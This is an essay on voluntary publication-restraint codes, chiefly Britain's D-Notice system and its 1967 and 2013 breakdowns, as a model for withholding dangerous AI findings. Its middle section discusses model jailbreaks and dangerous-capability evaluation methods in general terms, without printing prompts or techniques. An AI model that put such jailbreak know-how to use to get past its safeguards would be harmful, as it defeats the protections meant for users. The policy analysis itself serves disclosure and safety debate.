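# Voluntary publication restraint as a model for handling dangerous AI findings

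## What is a voluntary restraint code, and what would one for AI have to cover?

Voluntary publication restraint is the practice of withholding or delaying dangerous information by agreement, without a legal obligation to do so. A voluntary restraint code is the agreement itself. Britain has had such a code, the D-Notice system, since 1912. Under it, editors can ask an official adviser what to leave out of a story on defence or intelligence. During the Second World War, American newspapers and radio stations voluntarily followed a code written by the government's Office of Censorship. In 1939 and 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, physicists tried to persuade one another not to publish on nuclear fission. In the early 1980s, some American cryptographers began sending their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, before publication. In 2011, a US advisory board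 asked two scientific journals to leave out the details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between mammals.

AI developers now face the same kind of decision. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods. No standing code called for any of this, and it is unclear whether the older codes would be a good model for an AI code.

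### Information hazards

The usual term for the problem, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. In his everyday example, a burglar is more likely to succeed if he knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home, though the same true facts would be harmless in other hands.

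Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include film spoilers and knowledge that biases a juror. Restraint codes deal only with the narrower case in which someone uses information to harm someone else. The definition also leaves open what anyone should do about a hazard. Bostrom set aside the question of how the harms compare with the benefits of openness, so calling a finding an information hazard means only that it has potential harms to weigh against those benefits.

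Bostrom's account of the forms a hazard can take matters more for designing a code. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable reader can develop without help, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone singles out a dangerous fact from the many already public, which spares an adversary a long search.

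A code can limit the spread of data much more easily than it can limit attention, because trying to hide a fact also draws attention to it. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. This is one reason for the public-domain exception, the rule that a code does not cover information already widely available. Bostrom thought that repeating a public fact could still do further harm, which a code with this exception would allow.

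### Between secrecy law and private discretion

Governments can restrict publication without relying on voluntary agreement. They can classify information and prosecute people who disclose it, or ask a court for an injunction against a newspaper. In the United States, information about nuclear weapons can be "born secret." The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, describes such information as classified by default and releasable only after a formal evaluation. Rules like these apply whether or not the author considers the information dangerous.

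At the other end is private discretion, where whoever holds the information decides alone and does not have to explain the decision. Much AI research stays unpublished in this way. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) reports that the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never played a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. The study overstates how little these companies disclose, because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many prefer to announce their work. Another researcher, Nur Ahmed, offered a commercial motive for not publishing, which is that AI companies gain little from disclosing technical advances. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding research for this reason or out of caution.

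A voluntary code sits somewhere between the two, and the British one is a fair guide to what "voluntary" means in practice. The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee, a joint body of officials and media representatives, runs it. According to the committee's *How the system works*, the notices that describe sensitive subjects have "no legal standing", and editors may accept or reject the advice in whole or in part. Officials cannot issue a notice without the consent of the media members. The system differs from private discretion because all the members work from the same terms, which their own representatives agreed to, and an editor in doubt can ask someone outside the newsroom.

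It can be hard to tell a voluntary code from private discretion. In February 2019 OpenAI decided on its own not to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news and spam. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reported that two other research groups then held back large versions of similar models. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer who had reproduced the full GPT-2, also wanted to help establish a norm, so he dropped his plan to release his version. Although nobody had signed an agreement, people were now withholding work because others had, and an unwritten code was beginning to form.

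The boundary between voluntary restraint and law is also unclear. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the US administration had asked the leading AI companies to pause mathematical work that could help break encryption. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances for such research and give the agency a first look at the findings. If a company pauses on request, knowing that an order may follow, its restraint is only weakly voluntary. For most of the historical codes, the state could likewise turn to an injunction, prosecution or secrecy order if restraint failed. It seems best to treat voluntariness as a matter of degree, and to ask in each case what would have happened to a member who refused.

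### Three kinds of AI finding

A code for AI would have to cover at least three kinds of finding, which differ in who holds them and, above all, in whether anyone can repair the damage after release.

A *capability finding* is a result showing what an AI system can do, or how to make one more capable. Developers usually hold these findings first because they have the unreleased models, although university groups also produce training methods that would count. Harm can come from the product of the work, such as a usable attack on a cipher, or from the news that the feat is possible, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Anthropic and OpenAI made their attacks harder to copy by withholding their methods, but since December 5 every intelligence service has known that the weaknesses exist and that current models can find them.

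The people who must defend against a capability finding need to know about it, and in the cryptography case that means nearly everyone who runs a computer system. They can move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, but the move is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. For other capability findings, there is no fix to install. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a feature of human eyesight, so a researcher who wants to give a discreet warning has no obvious vendor to contact.

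Secrecy also delays defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of decisions about releasing AI systems, Commey (2026) observes that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. A state agency may be able to steal a model or use a foreign one, while a hospital's IT department probably cannot, and in that case restriction can delay the hospital more than the agency. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since it also gives the capability to many opportunists who had no access before. Plenty of capability findings are also safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

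A *jailbreak* is an input or method that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Finding one does not require a laboratory, so ordinary users and outside researchers can have them as well as the companies. Jailbreaks are also much more ready to use than most capability findings, because a reader can often copy one and use it the same day. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, warns that publishing exact prompts, reusable templates or the procedures for transforming a prompt may make misuse easier. Publishing them would also make the test less reliable, because outsiders could no longer be sure that developers had not trained their models on the published material.

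The developer of the affected model needs to know about a jailbreak, and other developers may too if the method works on their models. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can usually fix the problem partly by retraining the model or filtering its inputs and outputs. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Commey also assumes, for modeling purposes, that sophisticated users can remove the default safeguards. Hiding a jailbreak for such a model keeps it from casual users but probably from few others.

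A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer and any outside evaluators it has given access hold the results. Some parts of a single report can be much more hazardous than others. A score alone does little more than draw attention to a model with a dangerous capability. The techniques testers used to get the most out of the model are closer to instructions, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes separating openness about evidence from openness about capability. For instance, researchers might share prompts and test records only with vetted colleagues who want to check a result.

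Far more people have a claim to see evaluation results than to see a jailbreak. Governments need them to decide whether to step in, customers need them to decide what to rely on, and the public has an interest in whether a company is about to release something dangerous. An evaluation result is a measurement, so it can't be fixed the way a flaw can. The developer can add safeguards, hold the model back, or do neither. Evaluation results are the hardest of the three to leave to a voluntary code, because they often embarrass the party that would withhold them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern is legitimate, but it is unrelated to keeping dangerous information from people who would misuse it.

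### Compliance, leaks and legitimacy

Whether a code works depends on what one wants from it, and it helps to keep three measures apart.

Compliance means that members both seek advice and follow it. A record showing that editors followed the advice they received can miss many who never asked for any. And where a code leaves the decision to the member, as Britain's does, an editor who hears the advice and publishes anyway has broken no rule. Crootof expects that "all norms enjoy only limited compliance", which seems right, but it can be difficult even to establish who complied. On December 6, 2026, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused their encryption work as asked. A day later Constantin, again citing Reuters, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had.

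The leak record is whether the information got out anyway. A code can fail on this count even if every member follows it, because a thief or someone who never joined may leak the information. In science, someone else may also rediscover a finding independently. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, so either company would have had the finding even if the other had stayed silent. Rediscovery is not a leak, but it has much the same effect on secrecy. It may well matter more for AI findings than it did for troop movements, which outsiders cannot work out from first principles.

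A code is legitimate if both the people it binds and the people it keeps uninformed have reason to accept it. British editors have representatives on the DSMA Committee and can refuse to comply, but their readers have neither representation nor a right of refusal. The committee's *Is the DSMA-Notice system a form of censorship?* answers that a voluntary system cannot by definition be censorship, which addresses only the editors' position. In the cryptography case, the uninformed included everyone whose data depended on the affected ciphers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of mixed messages that left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

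Crootof also described what she called the pretext problem, in which an organisation exaggerates a danger to justify withholding research it wants to keep secret for other reasons. She proposed that researchers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This helps legitimacy but weakens secrecy, because an explanation detailed enough to convince a sceptic may also help an adversary.

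### Why there is no success rate

Nobody can settle whether voluntary restraint works by counting the secrets that codes kept and lost, because the secrets still being kept are unknown. According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been discussing the encryption findings since the summer of 2026, and the secret held for months. Anyone compiling a list of successful restraint that October would have missed it. Failures are easier to find because they lead to court cases and bestselling books.

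The public record can greatly distort a code's success rate. Suppose a code covers 100 secrets over a decade, of which 90 hold and 10 leak. All ten leaks make the news, and five of the successes come to light years later in memoirs. A historian then has fifteen cases, ten of them failures, and might conclude that the code failed two times in three when it failed one time in ten. The record can also make a code look more effective than it was. Some secrets hold because no adversary wanted them, or because an adversary already had them and kept quiet, and a code deserves no credit for either. The people best placed to report a success also tend to be those who ran the code.

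Partial records exist. The DSMA Committee's secretary reports to its members twice a year on the guidance that editors sought and the advice they received. These reports give some idea of how often editors ask, but not of how often they should have asked and did not. For the wartime cases, historians can also use archives opened long afterwards, sometimes on both sides. Such evidence is much more useful for understanding how a particular secret held or escaped than for estimating how often secrets do. There is even less evidence for AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries along with the methods. Outsiders therefore cannot yet work out how long the silence lasted.

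## How does Britain's D-Notice system work?

Britain's code dates from 1912 and has run ever since, except during the two world wars, when official press censorship replaced it. It began because newspapers had reported naval movements and other military precautions during a diplomatic crisis in 1911. The government had drafted a bill to control the press in wartime, but leading editors did not welcome it, and officials sought an agreement instead. On 13 August 1912 the Secretary of the Admiralty met representatives of the War Office and the press associations, and they agreed to set up a joint committee. According to the DSMA Committee's *History*, the press obtained assurances that officials would ask for silence only on matters that really affected the national interest, and that editors would stay free to criticise policy.

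The 1912 agreement was stricter than today's in one respect, because the newspapers undertook to act on every decision the joint committee made. The committee's notices dealt with particular pieces of news, and provincial editors received them by telegram, which the local postmaster had to deliver in person. In 1971 standing notices replaced all of these. Each standing notice describes in general terms a kind of information on which editors should seek advice before publishing. There were twelve at first and six by 1993, when "D-Notices" became "DA-Notices" and the committee became the Defence Press and Broadcasting Advisory Committee (DPBAC). The number fell to five in 2000, and the present DSMA names date from 2015.

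### The committee and its notices

A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the DSMA Committee, which lists five other officials, from the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Foreign Office and the Cabinet Office. Twenty media members also sit on it, including executives from the BBC, ITV and Sky News, editors of national and regional newspapers, and representatives of book and magazine publishers. Their own organisations and trade bodies nominate most of them, so the government does not pick the people it has to negotiate with. The media members choose one of themselves as the committee's vice-chair.

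Officials draft new notices and amendments, but the media side can veto them, and this power matters more than its majority. Getting the media side's agreement can take a long time. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2024) record that the media side accepted a proposal to bring counter-terrorism policing under the notices nearly four years after it was first raised. Even then, the chairman promised to keep the addition extremely narrow, and the secretary was to report back every time he gave advice on it. Four years would be a long time to wait in a field that changes quickly, although the existing notices are so general that they often cover new dangers.

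There are five standing notices, which the committee publishes in full. The DSMA Committee's *Standing notices* sets out their subjects:

1. military operations, plans and capabilities
2. nuclear and non-nuclear weapons and equipment
3. the operations, methods and communications of counter-terrorism forces, special forces and the intelligence agencies
4. sensitive sites and other physical assets
5. people in sensitive jobs, and their families

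Each notice states its purpose, lists broad topics and asks editors to consult the secretary before publishing anything that might bear on them. The topics in the DSMA Committee's *Physical Property and Assets*, the fourth notice, include high-security military sites and critical national infrastructure, but the notice doesn't name any site. In the DSMA Committee's *DSMA Notices* (2021), an earlier text of all five, one entry under military operations reads only "Operational movements." Because the wording is so general, the committee can put the notices on a public website without revealing sensitive details. But an editor can seldom tell from a notice whether a particular detail is dangerous, and so needs someone to ask.

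### The secretary

That person is the committee's secretary, currently Geoffrey Dodds, a retired army brigadier. He shares a duty rota with two part-time deputies, so one of the three is always available. Until 2012 the secretary did almost all of this alone, with one deputy to cover absences. The secretary at the time explained in the DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2012) that this had worked well when newspapers had print deadlines and broadcasts were hours apart, but that the internet and 24-hour news had made it fragile.

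The secretary works for both sides, but the Ministry of Defence provides his office and salary and covers the system's running costs. The total is about £250,000 a year, according to the DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The chair and vice-chair appoint him jointly. He has access to secret official information and unpublished journalism, as far as he needs them to explain each side's position to the other. An independent review in 2015 recommended that the committee also have an independent chair, but the government refused, arguing that this might turn an advisory body into one that arbitrated disputes.

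The secretary's independence probably depends less on these arrangements than on editors' freedom to stop consulting him. Andrew Vallance, a former secretary, told Press Gazette that the government tended to see the system as "its own arm", and that editors would not come back to a secretary who acted improperly.

### A request from start to finish

Either journalists or officials can start the process. A newsroom may ask about a story it is preparing, or an intelligence agency may ask the secretary to step in after hearing that a television company has been filming its staff. Members of the public also write in, and the DSMA Committee (2026) reported that journalists, officials and the public each made about a third of the requests in the six months to April 2026.

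In June 2025, members of the protest group Palestine Action broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air base in Oxfordshire. Investigative journalists then looked at how well the air force protected its other airfields. The secretary later told the DSMA Committee that the journalists' photographs and Google Earth imagery showed a significant number of weak points, where the perimeter was a flimsy fence or just vegetation (DSMA Committee, *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence*, 2025).

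The secretary must first decide whether the material falls within a standing notice. Airfield perimeters fit best under the fourth. If nothing in a story falls within a notice, he has no grounds for advising against it, however unhappy officials may be. In 2024 a journalist who often consulted him was writing about Russian hacking of British computer systems, including those of the National Health Service. Several departments worried about the articles' knock-on effects, but nothing in them raised a concern under the strict wording of the notices, which the secretary followed.

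The secretary then asks the government department concerned what harm publication would do, and the department has to persuade him that secrecy is necessary. Sometimes he needs expert help to judge. One manuscript discussed by the DSMA Committee, about Cold War submarine operations more than thirty years old, made the secretary and his deputies uneasy. With the publisher's permission, they consulted a Royal Navy expert, who confirmed that retired submariners had probably told the author more than the Official Secrets Act allowed. Such checks can delay a book. The target is seven weeks, but clearing one book that the committee discussed in 2025 took far longer.

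The secretary then advised against publishing what the airfields' weak points were and where to find them, since this would help anyone planning another break-in. He was also concerned about families living inside the perimeters. Advisers often suggest a way to publish safely, such as blurring faces in a photograph, and they negotiate with the department so that as much as possible can be published.

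The editor makes the final decision. In this case the article ran without the airfields' names, their locations or the vulnerable sections of the imagery. Readers could still learn that the air force was guarding its bases badly, which was presumably what the ministry least wanted published, but an intruder could not have used the article to find the gaps.

This worked because the dangerous details were easy to separate from the parts of the story that served the public interest, as they often are. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record another example. The secretary did not object to an article reporting that American military aircraft were gathering at RAF Fairford, but he advised against speculating that British special forces had supported the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Other stories are harder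 to divide. Another article from 2025, about the failed prosecution of two British men accused of spying for China, focused on how the intelligence agencies had gathered their evidence. The secretary advised leaving out the methods. The journalist tried another draft but eventually accepted the advice, and the article never appeared.

### What the secretary may not do

The secretary has no authority to give rulings. He can advise only on national security, so he may not advise against publishing something because it would embarrass officials. The chairman, himself an official, said in 2024 that the government had many talented people who could explain why a department did not want an embarrassing story published. He wanted the secretary to keep strictly to the notices and to know that the committee would support him when he did.

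The secretary also does not weigh the public interest in a story. The DPBAC's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2013) record a discussion of this after the *Sunday Telegraph* had named a special forces soldier against advice, "as they were entitled to do". Some media members wondered whether the secretary should have more room to consider the public interest, but the officials and the secretariat replied that such judgements were not his to make. The editor therefore makes them, and is better placed to judge a story's value but may know only roughly what harm it could do.

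### Why editors are willing to ask

An editor who shows an unpublished story to the secretary, who is on the government's payroll, risks a rival hearing of it or the government going to court to block publication. Discussions between the media and the secretary are therefore confidential. He usually has to consult a department, so others in government may still learn of the story, but confidentiality limits what he may do with the material.

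The secretary also stays out of any legal action. A department that is worried enough can go to the police or seek an injunction, but it does so without him or the committee. When the government went to court over a leak of the personal details of Afghans seeking relocation to Britain, the secretary assured members that his office had played no part in the application. An editor who consults him is still bound by the Official Secrets Act.

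The committee cannot penalise editors for ignoring its advice. It describes the secretary's powers as "None, except those of argument and persuasion." Dodds defended this in Computer Weekly's *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, saying that if he could impose any sanction, "no member of the media would speak to me". A penalty might make editors more likely to follow advice, but it would also give them a reason not to ask for it, and the secretary can do little about a story he doesn't know about.

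### The public-domain exception

The notices do not cover information that is already widely available, but the DSMA Committee admits that judgements about what qualifies tend to be subjective. The secretary considers how and where the information has appeared, because a claim by a writer with no authority on an obscure website may have little effect. He may therefore advise an editor to leave out a detail that is already public.

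Sometimes the exception for material that is already public decides the case. In 2026 a production company was finishing a documentary about the Salisbury poisonings of 2018, when Russian agents used a nerve agent in an English city. A government department was concerned that the film would show classified decontamination techniques, but it considered the subject too sensitive to explain even to the secretary, who therefore could not advise. It later turned out that members of the armed forces had shot the footage and that it had been online for more than eight years. Channel 4 broadcast the documentary. If the department had briefed the secretary, the secretary might have pointed out that the footage was already public.

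The airfields story was less clear-cut. Anyone could look at the perimeters on Google Earth, but the journalists had picked out the weak points, and the secretary wanted to protect that selection. He took a similar position on Strava, a fitness app on which military personnel at highly sensitive bases had publicly shared their running routes. A journalist who had noticed this asked for advice, and the secretariat told him not to publish anything that could reveal a way into the sites, physical or electronic. In practice, data that nobody has noticed does not seem to count as widely available, which lets the code apply to some of what Bostrom called attention hazards. But this also makes the exception less predictable for editors, who cannot be sure that having a public source means the exception applies.

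### Published minutes and private letters

The committee publishes the minutes of its meetings and a summary of each half-yearly report, although freedom-of-information law does not oblige it to. The secretary's examples in the minutes usually leave out the names of the journalist and the newspaper. Readers can see what sort of advice he gives, but they have only his account of it. Publication also helps counter rumours. In 2013 a member of the public demanded details of D-Notices that had supposedly stopped newspapers reporting coastal erosion in East Yorkshire, but no such notices had ever existed.

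When a specific danger arises that the standing notices do not make clear, the secretary can write to all editors at once after consulting the department concerned. The letter identifies the subject it is meant to protect, so the secretary marks it private and not for publication.

The secretary sends very few letters. In 2012 Vallance told the committee that he had refused several requests from the intelligence agencies for more. He argued that if letters became commonplace, editors might start to ignore them and might also fail to ask for advice when they needed it. The media vice-chair agreed. Later secretaries have also sent few. The DSMA Committee (2024) reported one letter between April and October 2024, about a possible evacuation of British citizens from Lebanon. It was meant to protect small numbers of personnel on the ground, unlike the ships involved, whose movements the chairman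 said would have been impossible to hide. The DSMA Committee (2025) reported no letters in the following six months, and the secretary sent none in the year after that.

### Who is outside the system

The system depends on having an editor to advise, and on that editor being willing to listen. Some small British outlets have never followed the notices. The DSMA Committee acknowledges in *Does the DSMA-Notice system apply to the Internet?* that foreign newspapers and websites based overseas are beyond the system's influence. It remains unclear whether British internet service providers count as publishers.

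Online platforms barely take part in the system. In 2013 the committee expected social media companies to ignore an approach because they did not see themselves as news businesses. Dodds later spoke to several of them. He told Computer Weekly that they had understood the system's purpose and had not dismissed him out of hand, but that the idea "never got movement further up the chain". A distributed network such as Mastodon would be even harder to involve, since independent operators run its many servers and it has no head office to contact. The committee has had more success with digital news outlets, and the editor of The Register, a technology news site, is now a member.

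Few other countries have a similar system, and a 2010 survey of fifteen countries found none. Australia once had a notice system, but it fell into disuse. Two Australian academics visited London in 2024 to explore reviving it, and the British system's secretary concluded that the time was not right. He thought that Australia's severe secrecy laws left little room for a voluntary system and that the press and the government did not trust each other.

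Foreign publication can also end restraint in Britain, because of the public-domain exception. Dodds gave the example of British and American special forces working side by side. The Ministry of Defence does not release personal details of the troops. But if the details are published in the United States, they become widely available, and he can no longer advise British editors to withhold them.

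## How well have British editors kept to the code, and what broke it?

In the cases the committee publishes, editors who ask the secretary for advice usually follow it, but nobody counts how often editors publish without asking. The best evidence about why the code fails comes from a few well-documented breakdowns, and in several of them the government was more at fault than the press.

### Requests for advice

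In November 2013 the DSMA Committee reported 124 requests for advice over the previous half-year, closer to the historical norm than the two periods before it. It received 97 in the half-year to May 2016 (DSMA Committee, 2020). In the half-year to May 2020, which included the first months of the pandemic, it received only 48, against a historical average of 110 (DSMA Committee, 2020).

The number of requests has never fully recovered. The DSMA Committee's *DSMA Spring 2024 Minutes* (2024) describe 70 requests as a return to pre-pandemic levels, but that was well below the 2016 figure. A year later there were 40, the second-lowest number in ten years according to the DSMA Committee's *DSMA Spring 2025 Minutes* (2025). There were 59 and then 52 in the next two half-years. In April 2026 the DSMA Committee compared the 52 with a ten-year average of 65. That average has itself fallen, so the decline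 looks much smaller than it would in a comparison with 110.

Journalists make fewer than half of these requests. In the half-year to April 2025, the DSMA Committee recorded 18 from the media, 11 from officials and 11 from the public. It recorded 21 from the media in the next half-year and 19 in the one after that. That makes 58 media requests in eighteen months, or about three a month from all of Britain's newspapers, broadcasters and publishers combined.

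The secretary also thought the "quality" of requests had declined by April 2026, meaning fewer concerned matters of substance. Requests about special forces had fallen from 16 to 6 in six months, while 14 of the 52 requests were about the notice system itself. The chairman told the same meeting that the period had been one of the busiest on record for military operations. The media members said they were surprised there had not been more requests.

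None of the 151 requests in those eighteen months concerned cyber matters, although the committee had added the subject to the standing notices and asked the secretary to report on it at every meeting. Cyber is probably the existing subject closest to AI findings. There may have been no requests because stories about hacking seldom touch on Britain's own secret capabilities, or because the reporters who cover hacking don't know that the notices apply to them, or know and don't ask.

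The same difficulty affects all the figures. A fall in requests could equally mean that editors were avoiding the secretary or that they had fewer sensitive stories. In 2013, for example, the secretary reported that interest in special forces had dropped as operations in Afghanistan wound down. In 2025 the secretary told the committee that the rise and fall in the numbers "defied scientific analysis".

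The number of enquiries can also rise partly because the system is in trouble, as it did in 2013. The 124 enquiries reported that November came in the half-year when the *Guardian* published secret intelligence documents without consulting anyone. About two-thirds of that period's requests for advice came from the intelligence agencies, mostly because of those documents.

The DSMA Committee also sometimes reports breaches, but it uses the word narrowly. In 2013 the secretary explained that the *Guardian*, as a member of the Newspaper Publishers Association, was obliged to seek advice but not to accept it, so an editor who asks and then publishes against the advice has kept to the code. The *Sunday Telegraph* did this when it named Danny Nightingale, an SAS sniper whom a court martial had tried for holding an unauthorised weapon. The paper argued that naming him was in the public interest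 and that he did not mind. In May 2014 the committee reported no breaches in the previous six months, which is mildly encouraging, but the secretary could only have recorded breaches that somebody had noticed.

### The cable-vetting affair of 1967

On 21 February 1967 the *Daily Express* reported that the security authorities were routinely examining private cables and telegrams. That afternoon the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that the article was "a clear breach of two D Notices". But its author, Chapman Pincher, had asked the committee's secretary about the story five days earlier, who told him that no notice applied.

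The Attorney General later gave Parliament a detailed account of those five days, recorded in Hansard. He was defending the government, but much of his account came from evidence given to an independent inquiry. Pincher first telephoned the secretary, Colonel Lohan, on a Thursday. Lohan recalled talking for a few seconds about Post Office telegrams, while Pincher said he had told Lohan the whole story. The departments responsible then instructed Lohan to say that publication would breach the notices. Lohan never told them that he had already told Pincher it would not.

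Lohan and Pincher had lunch on the Monday, and Lohan came away thinking he had probably persuaded Pincher. By his own account, Lohan had at some point suggested putting the notices aside "so we can get on with the argument". Pincher promised to tell him what the editor decided. Shortly after six that evening, the paper decided to publish, but Pincher did not mention it when the two men spoke at half past six. Lohan found out at about 9.40, when the Glasgow edition was already printing.

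At 12.45 a.m. the editor of the *Express* accepted the official view and ordered the story removed. Five minutes later he learned that *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* were running it, so he put it back. *The Times* had learned of the story from the earlier edition of the *Express*. The *Mail* had held it for nearly a week, until Lohan told the paper it could go ahead because the *Express* was publishing. Each paper had less reason to hold back once the others were printing the story.

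Wilson asked three privy councillors, led by Lord Radcliffe, to investigate, and said that the government would rely on their judgment. They concluded that the article had not breached the notices. They based this on how people used the notices, since the wording itself seemed to favour Wilson. A notice from 1956 covered secret intelligence "methods and activities" in Britain, and Radcliffe's committee found it hard to see how those words could exclude cable vetting. But the prevailing practice was to apply the notice only to stories that touched particular cases and persons. Several editors testified that the article fell outside the notices, although two men from the *Daily Mail* disagreed. Lohan himself considered it "quite inadmissible" to call the article a clear breach.

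Officials at the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the security services had all assumed the broader reading. The two sides had read the same rule differently without noticing, because no earlier story had revealed the difference. Radcliffe's committee also saw a practical weakness in the narrow reading. An editor usually cannot tell whether a general story will expose a particular operation, and the security services can hardly explain all their operations to him.

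The government accepted most of the recommendations, including one to rewrite the 1956 notice, but rejected all three main findings about the article, maintaining that the *Express* had been inaccurate and had broken both the notices and the procedure. Its complaint about procedure was reasonable, because officials lost their chance to speak to the editor when Pincher failed to report his decision. It also said that publication had done potentially grave damage to national security, but it kept the details secret, so nobody outside the government could check.

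When Wilson presented the findings to Parliament in June, he said the system was "in danger of total collapse" (Hansard, 1967). He was probably exaggerating, since Radcliffe's committee had found that the system had worked effectively for years without much dissatisfaction among its users, and the committee that runs it survived the affair. But Wilson had publicly accused a newspaper of breaking a rule that the system's secretary had said did not apply, and he repeated the accusation after his own inquiry had rejected it. Editors could see that they might be blamed even if they asked for advice.

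*Britain's Watergate*, Moran's (2012) chapter on the affair, describes a hostile press and a dismayed Cabinet. Wilson later called his behaviour "gratuitous" and counted it among his most damaging mistakes in office. In 1968 Donald McLachlan wrote that "the world of the D-Notices can now never be the same again". There are no counts of requests from the period to show whether editors became less willing to ask.

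Wilson also considered adding a court of appeal or some form of arbitration for disputes like this one, an idea Radcliffe's committee had rejected. Anthony Barber, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that a ruling nobody had to obey would add a useless step, while a binding one would mean the system was no longer voluntary. His objection still seems sound. Clearer notices and a better-informed secretary could have prevented the quarrel without an arbitrator.

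### The *Guardian* and the Snowden documents

In June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing material from documents that Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had taken from the NSA. The early stories worried the intelligence agencies. On 7 June Geoffrey Dodds, then a deputy secretary, sent all editors a letter marked "not for publication", which Press Gazette printed anyway. The letter reminded editors of the notice on intelligence but acknowledged that none of the recent articles had broken the guidelines.

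About ten days later the *Guardian* reported that British intelligence had spied on delegates to the 2009 G20 summit. Press Gazette revealed that the paper had not consulted the secretary first. The *Guardian* had an obligation to seek advice, so this was a much clearer breach than the *Express*'s in 1967.

The minutes of November 2013 give two reasons. The editor feared that if he shared the story with the secretariat, the government might hear of it and obtain an injunction. The media members also believed that the paper had misunderstood the code's promise of confidentiality. The *Guardian* had made the same choice in 2010, before publishing the WikiLeaks documents on the war in Afghanistan. Its lawyers warned that contacting the British and American governments in advance might expose it to legal action, and *Press Gazette* reported that the paper had avoided the committee because it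 feared an injunction from the Ministry of Defence.

Even if the paper was wrong to distrust the secretary, it was right to expect legal pressure from the government. DW's *Muzzling the press* (2013) reports that in the summer of 2013 the prime minister's office forced the editor, Alan Rusbridger, to destroy hard drives holding Snowden's documents by threatening legal action. Glenn Greenwald, the journalist who had obtained the files, had said he held multiple copies, so the destruction did little to keep them secret. But it showed that an editor with such a story had to worry about legal threats as well as whether the secretary would be discreet.

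The *New York Times* was publishing the same details at the same time. The secretary admitted that even if the *Guardian* had asked for and followed advice, highly sensitive information about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could still have come out in New York and spread online within hours.

Once the information was public, the public-domain exception would have freed British editors to repeat it. Asking for advice could have lost the *Guardian* an exclusive without keeping the secret.

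Towards the end of July the *Guardian*, which had ignored the committee a few months earlier, began to seek its advice and agreed to leave out certain highly sensitive details. By then the paper had arranged with its overseas partners to coordinate what they published, so it could pass the secretary's advice on to the *New York Times* and others. The secretary believed that this had helped to guide their disclosures, although the committee had no influence of its own over American newspapers. In 2014 Paul Johnson, the *Guardian*'s deputy editor, joined the committee.

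The government made this reconciliation harder. In October 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, implied that the government might use D-Notices together with injunctions as "tougher measures" against the disclosures. This link between D-Notices and injunctions was what had kept the *Guardian* away. The secretary had to explain to worried enquirers how the system worked. The committee's vice-chair, who represents the media, suggested that someone brief the prime minister's office. He also complained that the chairman had missed two meetings in a row and that senior officials were sending substitutes.

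### Were 99% of the media still committed?

At the November 2013 meeting, the vice-chair reported that the media members, despite their diverse views, had agreed that "99% of the media" remained committed to the system. The minutes give no source for the number, which seems more like a figure of speech than a survey result. The media members who offered it had also chosen to sit on the committee.

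There is some evidence that editors are committed to the system. The *Guardian* returned to it within weeks, and nearly all newspapers defended it when they learned in early 2014 that the government was planning a review. But an editor who sincerely supports the system can still fail to recognise a story that falls under a notice, or decide that a particular story is too important to risk. The low number of media requests since then is hard to reconcile with 99% of the media actively using the system, though many local papers and magazines may go years without a relevant story.

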